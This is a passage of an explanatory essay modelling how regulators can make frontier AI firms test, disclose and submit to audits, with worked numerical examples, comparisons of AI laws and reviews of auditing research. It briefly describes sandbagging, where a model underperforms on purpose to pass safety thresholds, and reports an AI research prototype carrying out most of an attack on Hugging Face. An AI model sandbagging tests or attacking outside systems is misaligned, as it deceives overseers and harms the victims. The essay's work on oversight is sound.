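A regulator can respond by requiring the test itself. Suppose the test costs 2 and the prior probability of danger is 0.1. A firm then saves 3 by not testing, so an expected penalty of 3 for skipping the test is enough to make it test. A firm that has found a danger will reveal it only if the expected penalty for hiding it is at least 10. The regulator has to enforce both duties, because a firm that only has to disclose will avoid the test, and a firm that only has to test will hide a bad result.

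Alternatively, the regulator can block every untested system. The firm then expects 9 − 2 = 7 from testing and nothing otherwise, so it tests, and the regulator gets 9 before counting the cost of the test. But the regulator must be able to commit to blocking, because once a firm presents an untested system, the regulator would gain 5 by allowing it. A firm that expects the regulator to give in won't test. With either remedy, somebody also has to judge whether the test was serious, since a firm may prefer a test that dangerous systems can pass.

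### When efficient enforcement discourages investigation

Looking for danger also takes staff and computing power away from building the product. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) centers its model on this tradeoff. The paper cites OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not provide them, and later disbanded the team.

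In the model, a firm devotes a share p of its resources to investigating harm and the rest to developing the product. The more it investigates, the less likely the product is to succeed. With probability p, the investigation publicly reveals how harmful the product is. The regulator can act only after launch and cares about consumers, not about the firm's profit. If the harm is known, the regulator can ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm up to the amount of its profit. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can pay for its own investigation, and the law may also let it ban the product without proof.

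Figueroa and colleagues prove that the firm investigates nothing whenever the regulator makes the best decisions for society after launch. The reason depends on how much harm people expect. If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total benefit, the regulator allows a product whose harm remains unknown, so the firm's findings could only bring it a fine or a ban.

If a product's expected harm exceeds its total benefit, it is best to ban the product unless somebody shows that the harm is acceptable. The firm would then have a reason to investigate if it could keep the profit from an approved product. But the regulator also has to be willing to investigate, and it ignores that profit. It will investigate as much as it should only if the law lets it collect the whole profit as a fine, which leaves the firm with no reason to prove that the harm is acceptable.

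A simplified example shows both effects. A product earns the firm 10. Its harm is moderate with probability 0.7, in which case the regulator allows it for a fine, and severe otherwise, in which case the regulator bans it. The regulator does no investigation of its own, and development succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the regulator bans unexamined products and the fine is L, the firm's expected profit is

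(1 − p) × p × 0.7 × (10 − L).

This is highest at p = 1/2 for any fine below 10. If the regulator allows unexamined products, the firm's expected profit is highest at p = 0.

| Unexamined products | Fine for moderate harm | Resources spent on investigation | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 4 | None | 10 |
| Banned | 4 | Half | 1.05 |
| Banned | 10 | No reason to investigate | 0 |

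The ban gets the firm to investigate, but it has serious drawbacks. The firm develops the product successfully only half the time, and its investigation is conclusive only half the time. Figueroa and colleagues find that a firm whose product is certain to be banned if it has no proof spends more on investigation than is good for society.

Their remedy is to ban unexamined products and limit fines, so that a firm that reveals an acceptable harm keeps some of its profit. The regulator's budget may also have to be smaller than would otherwise be best, because a firm won't investigate if it expects the regulator to do so. The 2025 draft of the paper, *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, says the regulator should be "lenient" with firms that produce proof of harm. The remedy can restore the ideal amount of investigation only if the expected harm is greater than the benefit to consumers. If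 the expected harm is smaller, the regulator allows unexamined products, and no combination of these tools gets the firm to investigate.

Even where the remedy is possible, it may not be worth the distortion it causes. In one set of numerical solutions, a product is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm would ideally devote 40 percent of its resources to investigation, but under the best available rules it investigates nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, the ideal is 43 percent, and the best rules get the firm to devote 38 percent by banning unexamined products, even though the total benefit of 2 exceeds the expected harm. The running example needed the same commitment at a prior of 0.1.

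Competition has a mixed effect on investigation. Figueroa and colleagues consider two firms racing to win a market, where either firm's findings become public. In their example, a monopolist would spend 47.5 percent of its resources on investigation. If the winner depends mostly on how much each firm spends on development, neither firm investigates. If luck plays a large part, each spends about 31 percent on investigation, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is 52 percent. AI firms that believe a small lead decides the market probably behave more like the firms that don't investigate.

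Lenience can weaken deterrence. If a firm could remove a moderate harm by spending 3 on a safer design, it would do so to avoid a fine of 4 but not a fine of 2. The model leaves out this effect because it covers products like asbestos, whose harm is fixed and hard to reduce. AI firms can retrain a model or add safeguards, so the fine affects both how dangerous the product is and what the firm finds out about it. A regulator can keep more of the deterrent by fining a firm less for a harm it reports than for the same harm discovered by someone else.

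The model also assumes that everybody sees what the firm finds. Figueroa and colleagues expect that if firms could conceal their findings, a regulator would investigate more and ban more readily, which could increase or reduce firms' own efforts to learn. A ban on unexamined products gives firms a reason to investigate, but also gives those with bad results a reason to hide them. The disclosure laws for frontier AI try to address this concealment.

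### What the laws require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, a voluntary code of practice tells firms how to meet their duties under the AI Act. The table is based mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison of the rules as of January 2026. The European column covers models with systemic risk at firms that signed the code.

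| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | The firm describes its own method, including for internal use | Same | The firm evaluates models throughout their life |
| Publishing | Safety framework, with changes published within 30 days; a report before each new frontier model is released | Same | Summary of training content |
| Reporting to the regulator | Summary of internal risks every quarter | Same, plus registration every two years | Safety framework; a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
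| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before release, so an untested system isn't blocked by default. They come closer to imposing a duty to test. The two state laws require a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and to review its assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. But the developer chooses the method, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines extensive use.

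The European code goes further, requiring evaluations at every stage of a model's life and again when the model gains computing power or new tools. But it leaves much to the firm's judgment, since a firm must reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. A firm that has run no new tests has fewer such grounds, so the rule may give firms a reason not to test.

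The state laws have a similar weakness, because the firm sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that the firm assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February. By March it may have quite different abilities, even though no single change was large enough to report.

Because the quarterly summaries are due on fixed dates, firms with nothing to hide file them too, so the regulator can treat a missing summary as a bad sign. This is harder in California than in New York, because California has no register of the firms that have to report. But a summary filed on time can still understate the risks.

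California relies partly on employees to catch such omissions. A large developer there must let staff who work on serious risks report concerns anonymously, and must give those who do monthly updates on its response. New York's law has no such provision. An employee can reveal that a firm hid a test result, but not the result of a test it never ran.

### A breach reported weeks later

Incident reports have no fixed date, so a regulator that has heard nothing can't tell whether a firm is late or has nothing to report. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of its breach of an Australian government portal and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Even 10 days is longer than New York's 72 hours or the five days that the European code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. The report would meet California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned of the breach on or after 26 August.

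The comparison shows how the time limits differ, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any of them. New York's law wasn't yet in effect, and each set of rules has its own definition of a reportable incident. A report to an American state might not have reached Australia either. Kwon and Casper list the bodies to which California's officials may pass such reports: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. A country whose systems an AI firm may breach therefore needs its own reporting duty or an agreement with the firm's home government.

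Delay matters because a victim can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. Hugging Face could respond in July only because it had detected the intrusion itself.

A reporting deadline also lets a regulator learn more from a firm's silence. Suppose a firm has one serious incident every 20 months on average and takes a month to report each one. On any given day, there is about a 5 percent chance that it has an unreported incident. If it reports within three days, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. These figures cover only incidents the firm knows about.

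If the reporting deadline is very short, a firm may not yet understand what happened, as OpenAI didn't in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in. A brief first notice followed by a full report would lose less time than waiting for a complete account, as long as the firm has to correct the first notice when it learns more.

If the time limit starts when a firm learns of an incident, the firm can also gain time by not investigating an alert. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for instance, came two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A law could remove that advantage by starting the limit at the first alert that a competent team would have followed up. The regulator would then have to examine the firm's logs to find out when that alert came.

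## Audits by a regulator who can bind itself and one who cannot

A duty to report helps a regulator only if firms expect someone to check their reports. Checking costs money, and a regulator has the least reason to pay for it when it trusts the reports. Firms that foresee this have more reason to lie. The effect of audits therefore depends on whether the regulator can commit to carrying them out.

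### Reports and audits in the running example

Suppose each firm must now tell the regulator whether its system is safe or dangerous. If the firm admits danger, the regulator blocks the system and imposes no fine. If the firm claims safety, the regulator can audit the claim at a cost of 2, and the audit always reveals the truth. If the audit shows that the firm lied, the regulator blocks the system and fines the firm 10. The fine only moves money from the firm to the state, so it doesn't count in society's payoff.

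Let α be the share of safety claims that the regulator audits, and suppose it allows the rest. A dangerous firm that lies expects

10 × (1 − α) − 10 × α = 10 − 20α,

and one that tells the truth gets 0. Auditing half of all claims therefore removes the gain from lying. (At exactly half, a dangerous firm is indifferent, and the convention here is that it tells the truth.) A regulator who can commit to this rate allows every safe system and blocks every dangerous one. It audits half of the 70 percent of systems that firms claim are safe, so society gets 7 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 2 = 6.3.

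When a regulator commits to auditing safety claims, only firms with safe systems make them, so the audits never find a false claim. A regulator that cannot commit would skip the audits to save money, and dangerous firms would then start to lie. But if they all lied, the regulator would audit every claim. In equilibrium, dangerous firms therefore lie with some probability, and the regulator audits a random share of the claims.

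The regulator audits some claims and not others only if an audit is worth exactly what it costs. If b is the probability that a safety claim is false, an audit prevents harm of 40b on average, so b must be 2/40, or 0.05. If x is the share of dangerous firms that lie, then

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.05, so x = 7/57,

or about 12 percent. Dangerous firms in turn lie only some of the time if the regulator audits half of all claims. Since the regulator does equally well whether or not it audits, society's payoff is the same as if it audited nothing while 12 percent of dangerous firms lied: 7 − 0.3 × 7/57 × 40, or about 5.5.

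| What the regulator does | Dangerous firms that lie | Safety claims audited | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits every system without asking for reports | – | – | 5 |
| Asks for reports, cannot commit | 12% | 50% | 5.5 |
| Commits to auditing every safety claim | 0% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Commits to auditing a random half | 0% | 50% | 6.3 |

The regulator audits 50 percent of the time whether or not it commits to auditing a random half, and the firms' expected profits are the same in both cases. The regulator gains 0.8 from committing only because dangerous firms know the audit rate before they report and can't hope that the regulator will audit less.

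Commitment matters more when audits are expensive. If an audit cost 10, a regulator that cannot commit would never audit, because perfect information is worth at most 8 in the running example. Every dangerous firm would claim to be safe, the regulator would block everything, and society would get 0. A regulator committed to auditing half of all claims would get 7 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5.

### What a higher fine changes

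With a fine of F, a dangerous firm is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the audit rate is 10 / (10 + F). A higher fine therefore lowers the audit rate in both games. The harm in the table comes from dangerous systems that the regulator allows without an audit.

| Fine | Audit rate | Dangerous firms that lie, no commitment | Harm, no commitment | Payoff, no commitment | Payoff with commitment |
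|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 12% | 0.74 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 25% | 12% | 1.11 | 5.5 | 6.65 |
| 90 | 10% | 12% | 1.33 | 5.5 | 6.86 |

When the regulator can commit to an audit policy, a higher fine lets it audit less at no extra cost, because nobody ever pays the fine. Without commitment, a higher fine doesn't reduce lying, because the share of dangerous firms that lie depends on how the cost of an audit compares with the harm it prevents, not on the fine. The regulator still audits less, but it catches fewer of the same number of liars, and the harm rises by as much as the spending on audits falls.

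A regulator who can't commit should therefore look for cheaper audits before it asks for higher fines. If an audit cost 1 instead of 2, only about 6 percent of dangerous firms would lie, and society would get 6.28, almost as much as it gets when the regulator can commit and an audit costs 2.

Fines do reduce lying if the auditor gains from collecting them. Suppose an agency keeps its fines and values the money as much as preventing harm. Exposing a lie is then worth 40 + F to the agency, where F is the fine. Raising the fine from 10 to 90 cuts the share of dangerous firms that lie from about 10 percent to under 4 percent, and raises society's payoff from 5.7 to about 6.5. But if audits can be wrong, such an agency could also profit from finding faults that don't exist.

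### Inspectors who announce their strategy

*Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the mathematical study of inspection to disarmament problems of the 1960s and covers its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. It also treats the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves the general result behind the running example. The inspector prefers to inspect only if there is a violation, and the inspected party prefers to violate only if there is no inspection. If neither can commit, the inspection rate depends only on the inspected party's payoffs, and the violation rate only on the inspector's. An inspector who commits chooses the same inspection rate, and the inspected party obeys. At that rate the inspected party is indifferent between obeying and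 violating, but it has to obey in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make obeying strictly better.

The rest of the paper deals with an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period while the other side counts the visits. Suppose a regulator can inspect an AI firm once in four quarters, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from an undetected one. The regulator's best plan is to hold the inspection in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/5 and in the last with probability 2/5. The firm obeys the rules until the inspection and violates them afterwards, so it commits an undetected violation whenever the inspection comes before the last quarter, which happens in three years out of five.

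Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomizing device. If the regulator spun a wheel every quarter and inspected with probability 1/2 each time, the firm could not use past inspections to predict the next one, and it would always obey. The regulator would need two inspections a year on average, and four in some years.

### Committing to part of a policy

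Economists call the wider problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) introduced it with people whose incomes vary and who alone know what they earned, unless somebody pays to verify it. An entrepreneur who owes an investor money has a reason to understate his income. The best contract resembles ordinary debt. The entrepreneur pays a fixed sum whenever he reports enough income to cover it, and the investor checks his books only when he reports less.

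In Townsend's contract, the investor verifies every low report, but the regulator in the running example does better by auditing safety claims at random. A random rate is harder to promise because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator audits every firm, but not whether it audits each one with probability 1/2. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, lists this as one reason commitment fails. Another is political pressure on a regulator to drop a rule that made sense in advance but looks wasteful once the firm has reported.

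Ahmadzadeh distinguishes a regulator's promise about how often it will inspect from its promise about what standards it will impose with and without an inspection. In his model, the regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm whose technology it can't observe, and the firm can shut down if the limit is too strict. A regulator who can commit only to standards can still make its inspections credible by setting a standard for uninspected firms so strict that they would refuse to operate. A shutdown would leave the regulator with nothing, so it prefers to inspect.

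A law could do the same for AI by banning the release of any system the regulator hasn't audited. In the running example, the regulator would get 10 − 2 = 8 from auditing a true safety claim and 0 from ignoring it, so it would audit every claim. Society would get 5.6, only slightly more than the 5.5 it would get without commitment. But if an audit cost 9, the ban would yield 0.7 × (10 − 9) = 0.7, while a regulator without commitment would get 0. Like a ban on untested systems, this one works only if the regulator can't waive it. In Ahmadzadeh's model, committing to inspections alone does no better than committing to standards alone, and sometimes does worse, because the regulator has to inspect some firms it would rather exclude.

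In Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), an agent knows more than the principal about how much spending is worthwhile but always wants to spend somewhat more than that. The agent decides whether to request an audit, so the principal commits only to the spending it will permit afterwards. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may spend anything up to the threshold without an audit, or request an audit and receive the efficient amount.

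The same rule could govern the size of an AI release. Suppose the ideal number of users, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 million, and only the firm knows it. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the actual number and s, in millions. The firm wants 2 million more users than s, and its loss is the square of the distance from that number. Without audits, the best cap is 8 million users, and the regulator's average loss is 2.93. If each audit adds 1 to the regulator's loss, the best cap with an escape clause is 1 million users. Every firm whose ideal number is higher than the cap asks for an audit and gets s, and the regulator's average loss falls to 0.93. If the regulator audited every firm, its average loss would be 1.

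When audits are more expensive, a principal with full commitment may do better by auditing only agents with moderate needs and letting those with the greatest needs spend freely. This sometimes requires the principal to permit spending it knows is wrong. Halac and Yared prove that a principal that can't commit to such inefficient decisions should use a threshold with an escape clause whenever audits are worthwhile. They note that budget rules for companies and governments often take this form.

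### A mediator between the firm and the regulator

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, asks what contract a principal should offer when it can't promise to audit. A principal that can commit trades off efficiency against information rent, but Khalil finds that without commitment the rent is zero and the tradeoff is between efficiency and noncompliance, since some cheating must remain to make audits worthwhile. The principal also audits more often than it would with commitment, and asks a high-cost agent to produce more than a fully informed principal would ask for. In the running example, the audit rate is the same in both games because the regulator can adjust only the rate.

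Khalil assumes that the agent chooses from a menu that the principal can see. *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich 2015) shows that the principal can do better if the agent instead reports confidentially to a mediator. The mediator picks the contract and tells the principal whether to audit, but doesn't pass on the report. The mediator recommends auditing some honest agents of every type. The principal can't tell which agents those are, so the audits remain worth their cost.

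The idea works well in the running example. Suppose every firm tells a mediator the truth. The mediator recommends that the regulator audit a random half of the firms that report safe systems and about 6 percent of those that report dangerous ones. It tells the regulator to allow the other safe systems and block the other dangerous ones. Safe systems selected for audit then make up 35 percent of all systems, and dangerous ones about 1.8 percent. A system in the audit group is therefore dangerous with probability 0.05, exactly enough to make an audit worthwhile. After each audit, the mediator reveals what the firm had reported, and the regulator fines only the firms that lied.

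A dangerous firm that lied to the mediator would face an audit with probability 1/2 and expect to gain nothing, so it tells the truth. The regulator has no reason to ignore the mediator's recommendations. Society gets 7 − 2 × 0.368, or about 6.26, compared with 6.3 under full commitment and 5.5 without a mediator. Higher fines also become useful again. With a fine of 90, the mediator needs to send only a tenth of safe systems for audit, and society gets 6.85.

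The scheme works only if the regulator doesn't learn which firms in the group reported safe systems. If it did, it would skip their audits, and dangerous firms would lie again. The mediator must still commit to following its own rule, but it doesn't pay for the audits, so it saves nothing by cancelling one. Pollrich suggests that a principal could hire consultants to negotiate the contract and advise on the audit. For frontier AI, the mediator would have to know which firms had admitted to dangerous systems and keep this from the regulator until the audits were over, which a legislature might find hard to accept.

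### Ways for a regulator to bind itself

The simplest device is a law that sets the audit rate. The European AI Act leaves the Commission free to decide when to evaluate a model, whereas a statute could require it to audit half of all safety claims. Anyone could count the audits at the end of the year, but the count wouldn't show how thorough they were, and a regulator that wants to save money can meet a quota with superficial checks. With only a few frontier firms, an exact quota also causes the problem in von Stengel's model. If the law requires exactly three audits for six claims and the regulator has already done three, the last firm to file knows it won't be audited.

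A public lottery avoids this by deciding each case separately. The regulator might announce that it will audit a claim if the last digit of the next national lottery draw is even. Neither side can predict or influence the draw, and everybody can see whether the regulator acted on it. The regulator also can't spare a firm with powerful friends without obviously breaking its commitment.

If the audit budget is earmarked, the regulator saves nothing by skipping an audit. But a fixed budget doesn't guarantee a fixed audit rate, because the rate depends on how many firms claim safety. Suppose there are 100 firms and enough money for 35 audits. If only the 70 safe firms claim safety, the regulator audits half of the claims and no dangerous firm gains by lying. But in one equilibrium, 7 in 12 dangerous firms also claim safety, so the budget covers only 40 percent of the claims. The regulator then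 allows two-thirds of unaudited systems, and society's payoff is 2.1 per firm instead of 6.3. A budget for 50 audits would rule out this equilibrium, because the regulator could audit half of the claims even if every firm claimed safety.

Legislators can also delegate audits to an agency that cares more about catching liars than they do, such as one that keeps the fines it collects. Pollrich cites a 1989 result by Melumad and Mookherjee that a government unable to commit to tax audits gains from delegating them to an independent agency while controlling its budget. He adds that the case for delegation may be weaker than it looks, because such studies compare delegation only with simple menus, not with a mediator.

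A regulator who could call on embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit, would have less need to commit to audits in advance. Once an evaluator has an office at the firm and access to its logs, each further check takes little extra work, so it is worth doing even when lies are rare.

### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

In the running example, a dangerous firm gets 0 if it admits the danger and −10 if an audit exposes a lie. The larger this difference, the fewer audits the regulator needs. Suppose a firm that admits danger may keep using its system for internal research, which is worth 4 to it. An audit rate of 30 percent instead of 50 is then enough to deter lying, and society gets 6.58 if the internal use harms nobody. But if internal use of a dangerous system did more than about 0.9 of harm, society would lose more than it saved on audits.

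The case for leniency is stronger when the harmful act has already happened. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) add self-reporting to a standard model in which an authority catches offenders only some of the time. They find that self-reporting saves enforcement costs, because the authority doesn't have to detect offenders who come forward. It also reduces risk, because those offenders' penalty no longer depends on whether they are caught.

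Suppose 20 of 100 firms have each had a serious undisclosed incident. The regulator inspects a quarter of all firms at a cost of 2 each and imposes a fine of 40 on any it finds hiding an incident, so a firm with an incident expects to pay 10. If the regulator offers a fine of 10 to firms that report themselves, the 20 firms are no worse off reporting. Suppose they all do. The regulator then inspects a quarter of the other 80, and its costs fall from 50 to 40. Firms take as much care as before to avoid incidents, because an incident still costs them 10. If the reduced fine were 5, firms would still report, but they would have less reason to take care.

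Self-reporting also depends on the regulator's commitment to inspect. Once all 20 firms with incidents have reported them, the regulator knows that the remaining firms have nothing to hide, so it would rather not inspect them. If firms expect inspections to stop, they will not report the next incident.

### The Danish tax experiment

There is good evidence that announced audit rates affect what people report, though it comes from individual taxpayers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyzes an experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

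Kleven and colleagues found that the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People whom the authority had audited the year before also reported substantially more, presumably because they now thought an audit more likely. An authority can therefore change behavior by announcing an audit rate, if people believe the announcement.

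The experiment also showed that evasion depends heavily on who reports the income. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, an earlier version of the paper, estimates that taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the authority, and on 37 percent of the income that taxpayers reported themselves. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so total evasion was only about 2 percent. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the researchers concluded that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because cheating is difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat. The estimates include only the evasion that auditors found, so the true rates may be higher.

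Most of what regulators know about unreleased AI systems comes from the firms themselves, like the self-reported 5 percent. Third parties could report some of it. A cloud company could report how much computing power a firm had rented, and a victim such as Hugging Face can report an attack. But nobody outside the firm can report the result of an internal safety test unless an evaluator was present. The Danish results also don't show that an AI firm would respond to a letter as taxpayers did. A large firm can hire lawyers to contest an audit, and it may gain much more from lying.

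### Two models from 2026

The next two models both let the auditor commit to an audit rate in advance, but they differ in what an audit can detect. In Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, many people apply for a benefit, such as income support for those with few assets, and some misreport their circumstances. An audit always detects a false report. The agency commits to a probability of auditing each possible report, which is either fixed in advance or depends on the whole set of reports it receives. Das and colleagues assume that when applicants are indifferent or there are several equilibria, applicants do whatever is worst for the agency.

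This pessimism affects which audit rate the regulator should choose in the running example. At an audit rate of exactly half, dangerous firms are indifferent about lying, and if they all lied, society would get 7 − 6 − 1 = 0 instead of 6.3. At 51 percent, they all strictly prefer the truth, and society gets 6.29. A regulator should therefore audit slightly more than the theoretical minimum, especially since it can only estimate what approval is worth to a firm. The paper's model may also have no best policy, because the agency can always do slightly better by moving closer to the point of indifference. Das and colleagues provide a fast method for finding nearly optimal policies.

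They also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt an agency that can commit, in line with the fines in the running example. Letting audit rates depend on the reports brings no advantage in their model. But this result requires so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern of reports, which isn't true of frontier AI firms.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies an auditing problem specific to AI. When people ask a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's influence from models it has already trained. Doing this without retraining from scratch is called machine unlearning. More thorough unlearning makes the model perform worse, so the company is tempted to do too little. The auditor can't observe how thorough the unlearning was and can only run statistical tests, each of which may miss a violation.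 If the model fails any test, the auditor fines the company and orders it to correct the model.

Lin, Ding and colleagues compare an auditor who keeps the number of tests secret with one who commits to a number and announces it. The auditor always does better by announcing the number, because the company then adjusts its unlearning to the testing it knows will happen. In the simulations, the company also does better. They report that announced audits raise the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent, but this is relative to an earlier method, not to secret audits. A percentage that large usually means that the starting value was close to zero.

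The model also predicts that an auditor may test less as deletion requests increase. With more data to remove, thorough unlearning does more damage to the firm's AI system, so the firm does less of it, and each test becomes more likely to expose the violation. This prediction depends on how much easier larger violations are to detect, which an auditor would have to establish for each kind of test. An auditor can announce the number of tests without revealing their content. A firm that knew the exact questions in a safety test could train its system to pass them.

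## Designing audits of frontier AI firms

Audits of real AI systems miss dangers, unlike audits in the running example, which always exposed lies about safety. Each miss lets a dangerous system through and makes lying less risky for the next firm.

### What an imperfect audit can deter

Suppose the regulator commits to auditing a share α of safety claims, an audit exposes a false claim with probability d, and the fine is F. A dangerous firm that lies then expects

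10 − αd(10 + F),

so it tells the truth if

αd ≥ 10 / (10 + F).

With a fine of 10, the right-hand side is 0.5. If audits detect only 40 percent of false claims, a liar expects to earn 2 even when the regulator audits every claim. The fine must reach 15 to remove that expected gain. Without any fine, only a perfect audit of every claim would deter lying, because a firm caught lying would be no worse off than one that had admitted the danger.

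| Detection rate | Smallest fine that deters lying if the regulator audits every claim | Share of claims it must audit with a fine of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 40 | No share is enough |
| 0.1 | 90 | No share is enough |

The fine also affects what a clean result means. If every dangerous firm lies and audits catch 40 percent of them, a system that passes is still dangerous with probability 0.18 / 0.88, or just over 0.2. The regulator would block it anyway, so the audit would be worthless. With a fine of 15, dangerous firms stop lying, so the regulator can allow every system that passes, and society gets 7 − 0.7 × 2 = 5.6 from the same audit.

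This calculation uses one detection rate for all dangers, but a lying firm often knows its system's flaws and how likely an audit is to find them. Suppose half of dangerous systems have obvious flaws, which audits find 80 percent of the time, and the other half have hidden flaws, which audits never find. The average detection rate is still 0.4, but a fine of 15 deters only the firms with obvious flaws. If the regulator audits every claim and allows the systems that pass, society gets 7 − 0.15 × 40 − 0.85 × 2 = −0.7. No fine would deter the remaining liars, because audits never catch them.

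False alarms cost safe firms money. If a firm gains 10 from a false claim, and an audit catches 40 percent of false claims but also flags one safe system in ten, a safe firm loses 10 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 2.5 on average at the lowest audit rate that deters lying. This loss is the same whatever the fine, because a higher fine lets the regulator audit fewer firms but makes each wrongly flagged firm pay more.

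### Why audits miss dangers and fines stay low

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give several reasons why an audit of an AI system may miss a danger. Auditors often have a few weeks and can only query the model. Some abilities appear only with skillful prompting or the right tools, so a short test may miss them. A model may also underperform on purpose to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. A firm that has seen the test questions can train its model to answer them.

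Some of these problems have partial remedies. Auditors can test a version of the model without safeguards to see the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. They can also run tests in an environment the firm cannot observe, and include marked questions to find out later whether the firm trained on them. None of these measures ensures that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

A regulator may be unable to make up for weak detection with larger fines, because the law may cap them and a small firm may be unable to pay them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European AI Act's limit is 3 percent of turnover, which for a firm with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, a hundred times the higher Illinois limit.

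### A model, a claim or a whole firm

An audit can examine a model, a particular claim or the whole firm. Testing a model shows how that version behaves under the test conditions. Auditors need the relevant records to check a claim, such as that the firm completed its safety tests before release. Even a true claim may be of little use in judging danger, because the firm chose what to claim.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole firm, since a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An audit might cover only a well-behaved public product while the firm runs riskier research models with wider permissions. The firm might loosen a filter or add a tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can still do harm when software chains many of its actions. The public service might be secure while the model's weights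 are poorly protected, so a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of the first problem. An audit of OpenAI's public models could have been accurate without mentioning the research prototype that carried out most of the attack.

In their proposal, a whole-firm audit covers the firm's AI systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Large training runs use a lot of hardware, so a firm can't easily hide a major model if auditors can account for all of its computing power. A gap in the accounts might mean a secret training run or just poor records, and either would be worth knowing about.

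### How firms respond to gaps in an audit

A firm has less reason to reduce harm in the parts of its work that it knows auditors see least clearly. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this effect for audits that must protect the privacy of people in the data. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. More privacy requires more noise, so the auditor learns less.

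In the model, the auditor divides limited staff time for following up on evidence, and limited accuracy, among different kinds of harm. The firm sees this division and then puts its safety work where remaining harm would be most exposed to the audit. One of the paper's examples has three kinds of harm, each equal to 1 if the firm does nothing, and society cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. The table compares an auditor who treats all three alike with one who gives the first 60 percent of the follow-up time and 80 percent of the accuracy.

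| Remaining harm | Equal attention | Most attention to the first kind |
|---|---|---|
| First kind (weight 3) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Second kind (weight 1) | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Third kind (weight 1) | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Weighted total | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Unweighted total | 2.51 | 2.59 |

When one of the three kinds of harm matters most, the auditor does better by concentrating on it, although the firm then neglects the other two. But if the auditor is wrong and all three matter equally, concentrating on one makes total harm slightly worse.

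Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven visibility makes things worse only in a symmetric case with two kinds of harm, where the less visible kind matters at least as much. In other cases, it can make things better or worse. They also offer no evidence that anyone audits AI under such privacy limits yet.

Privacy rules aren't the only cause of this response, however. If auditors test public models thoroughly and barely look at internal ones, a firm that cares mainly about its audit results will move its safety staff to the public models. Auditors who can't examine everything can at least leave the firm unsure what the next audit will cover.

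### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
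| 3: high | Years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

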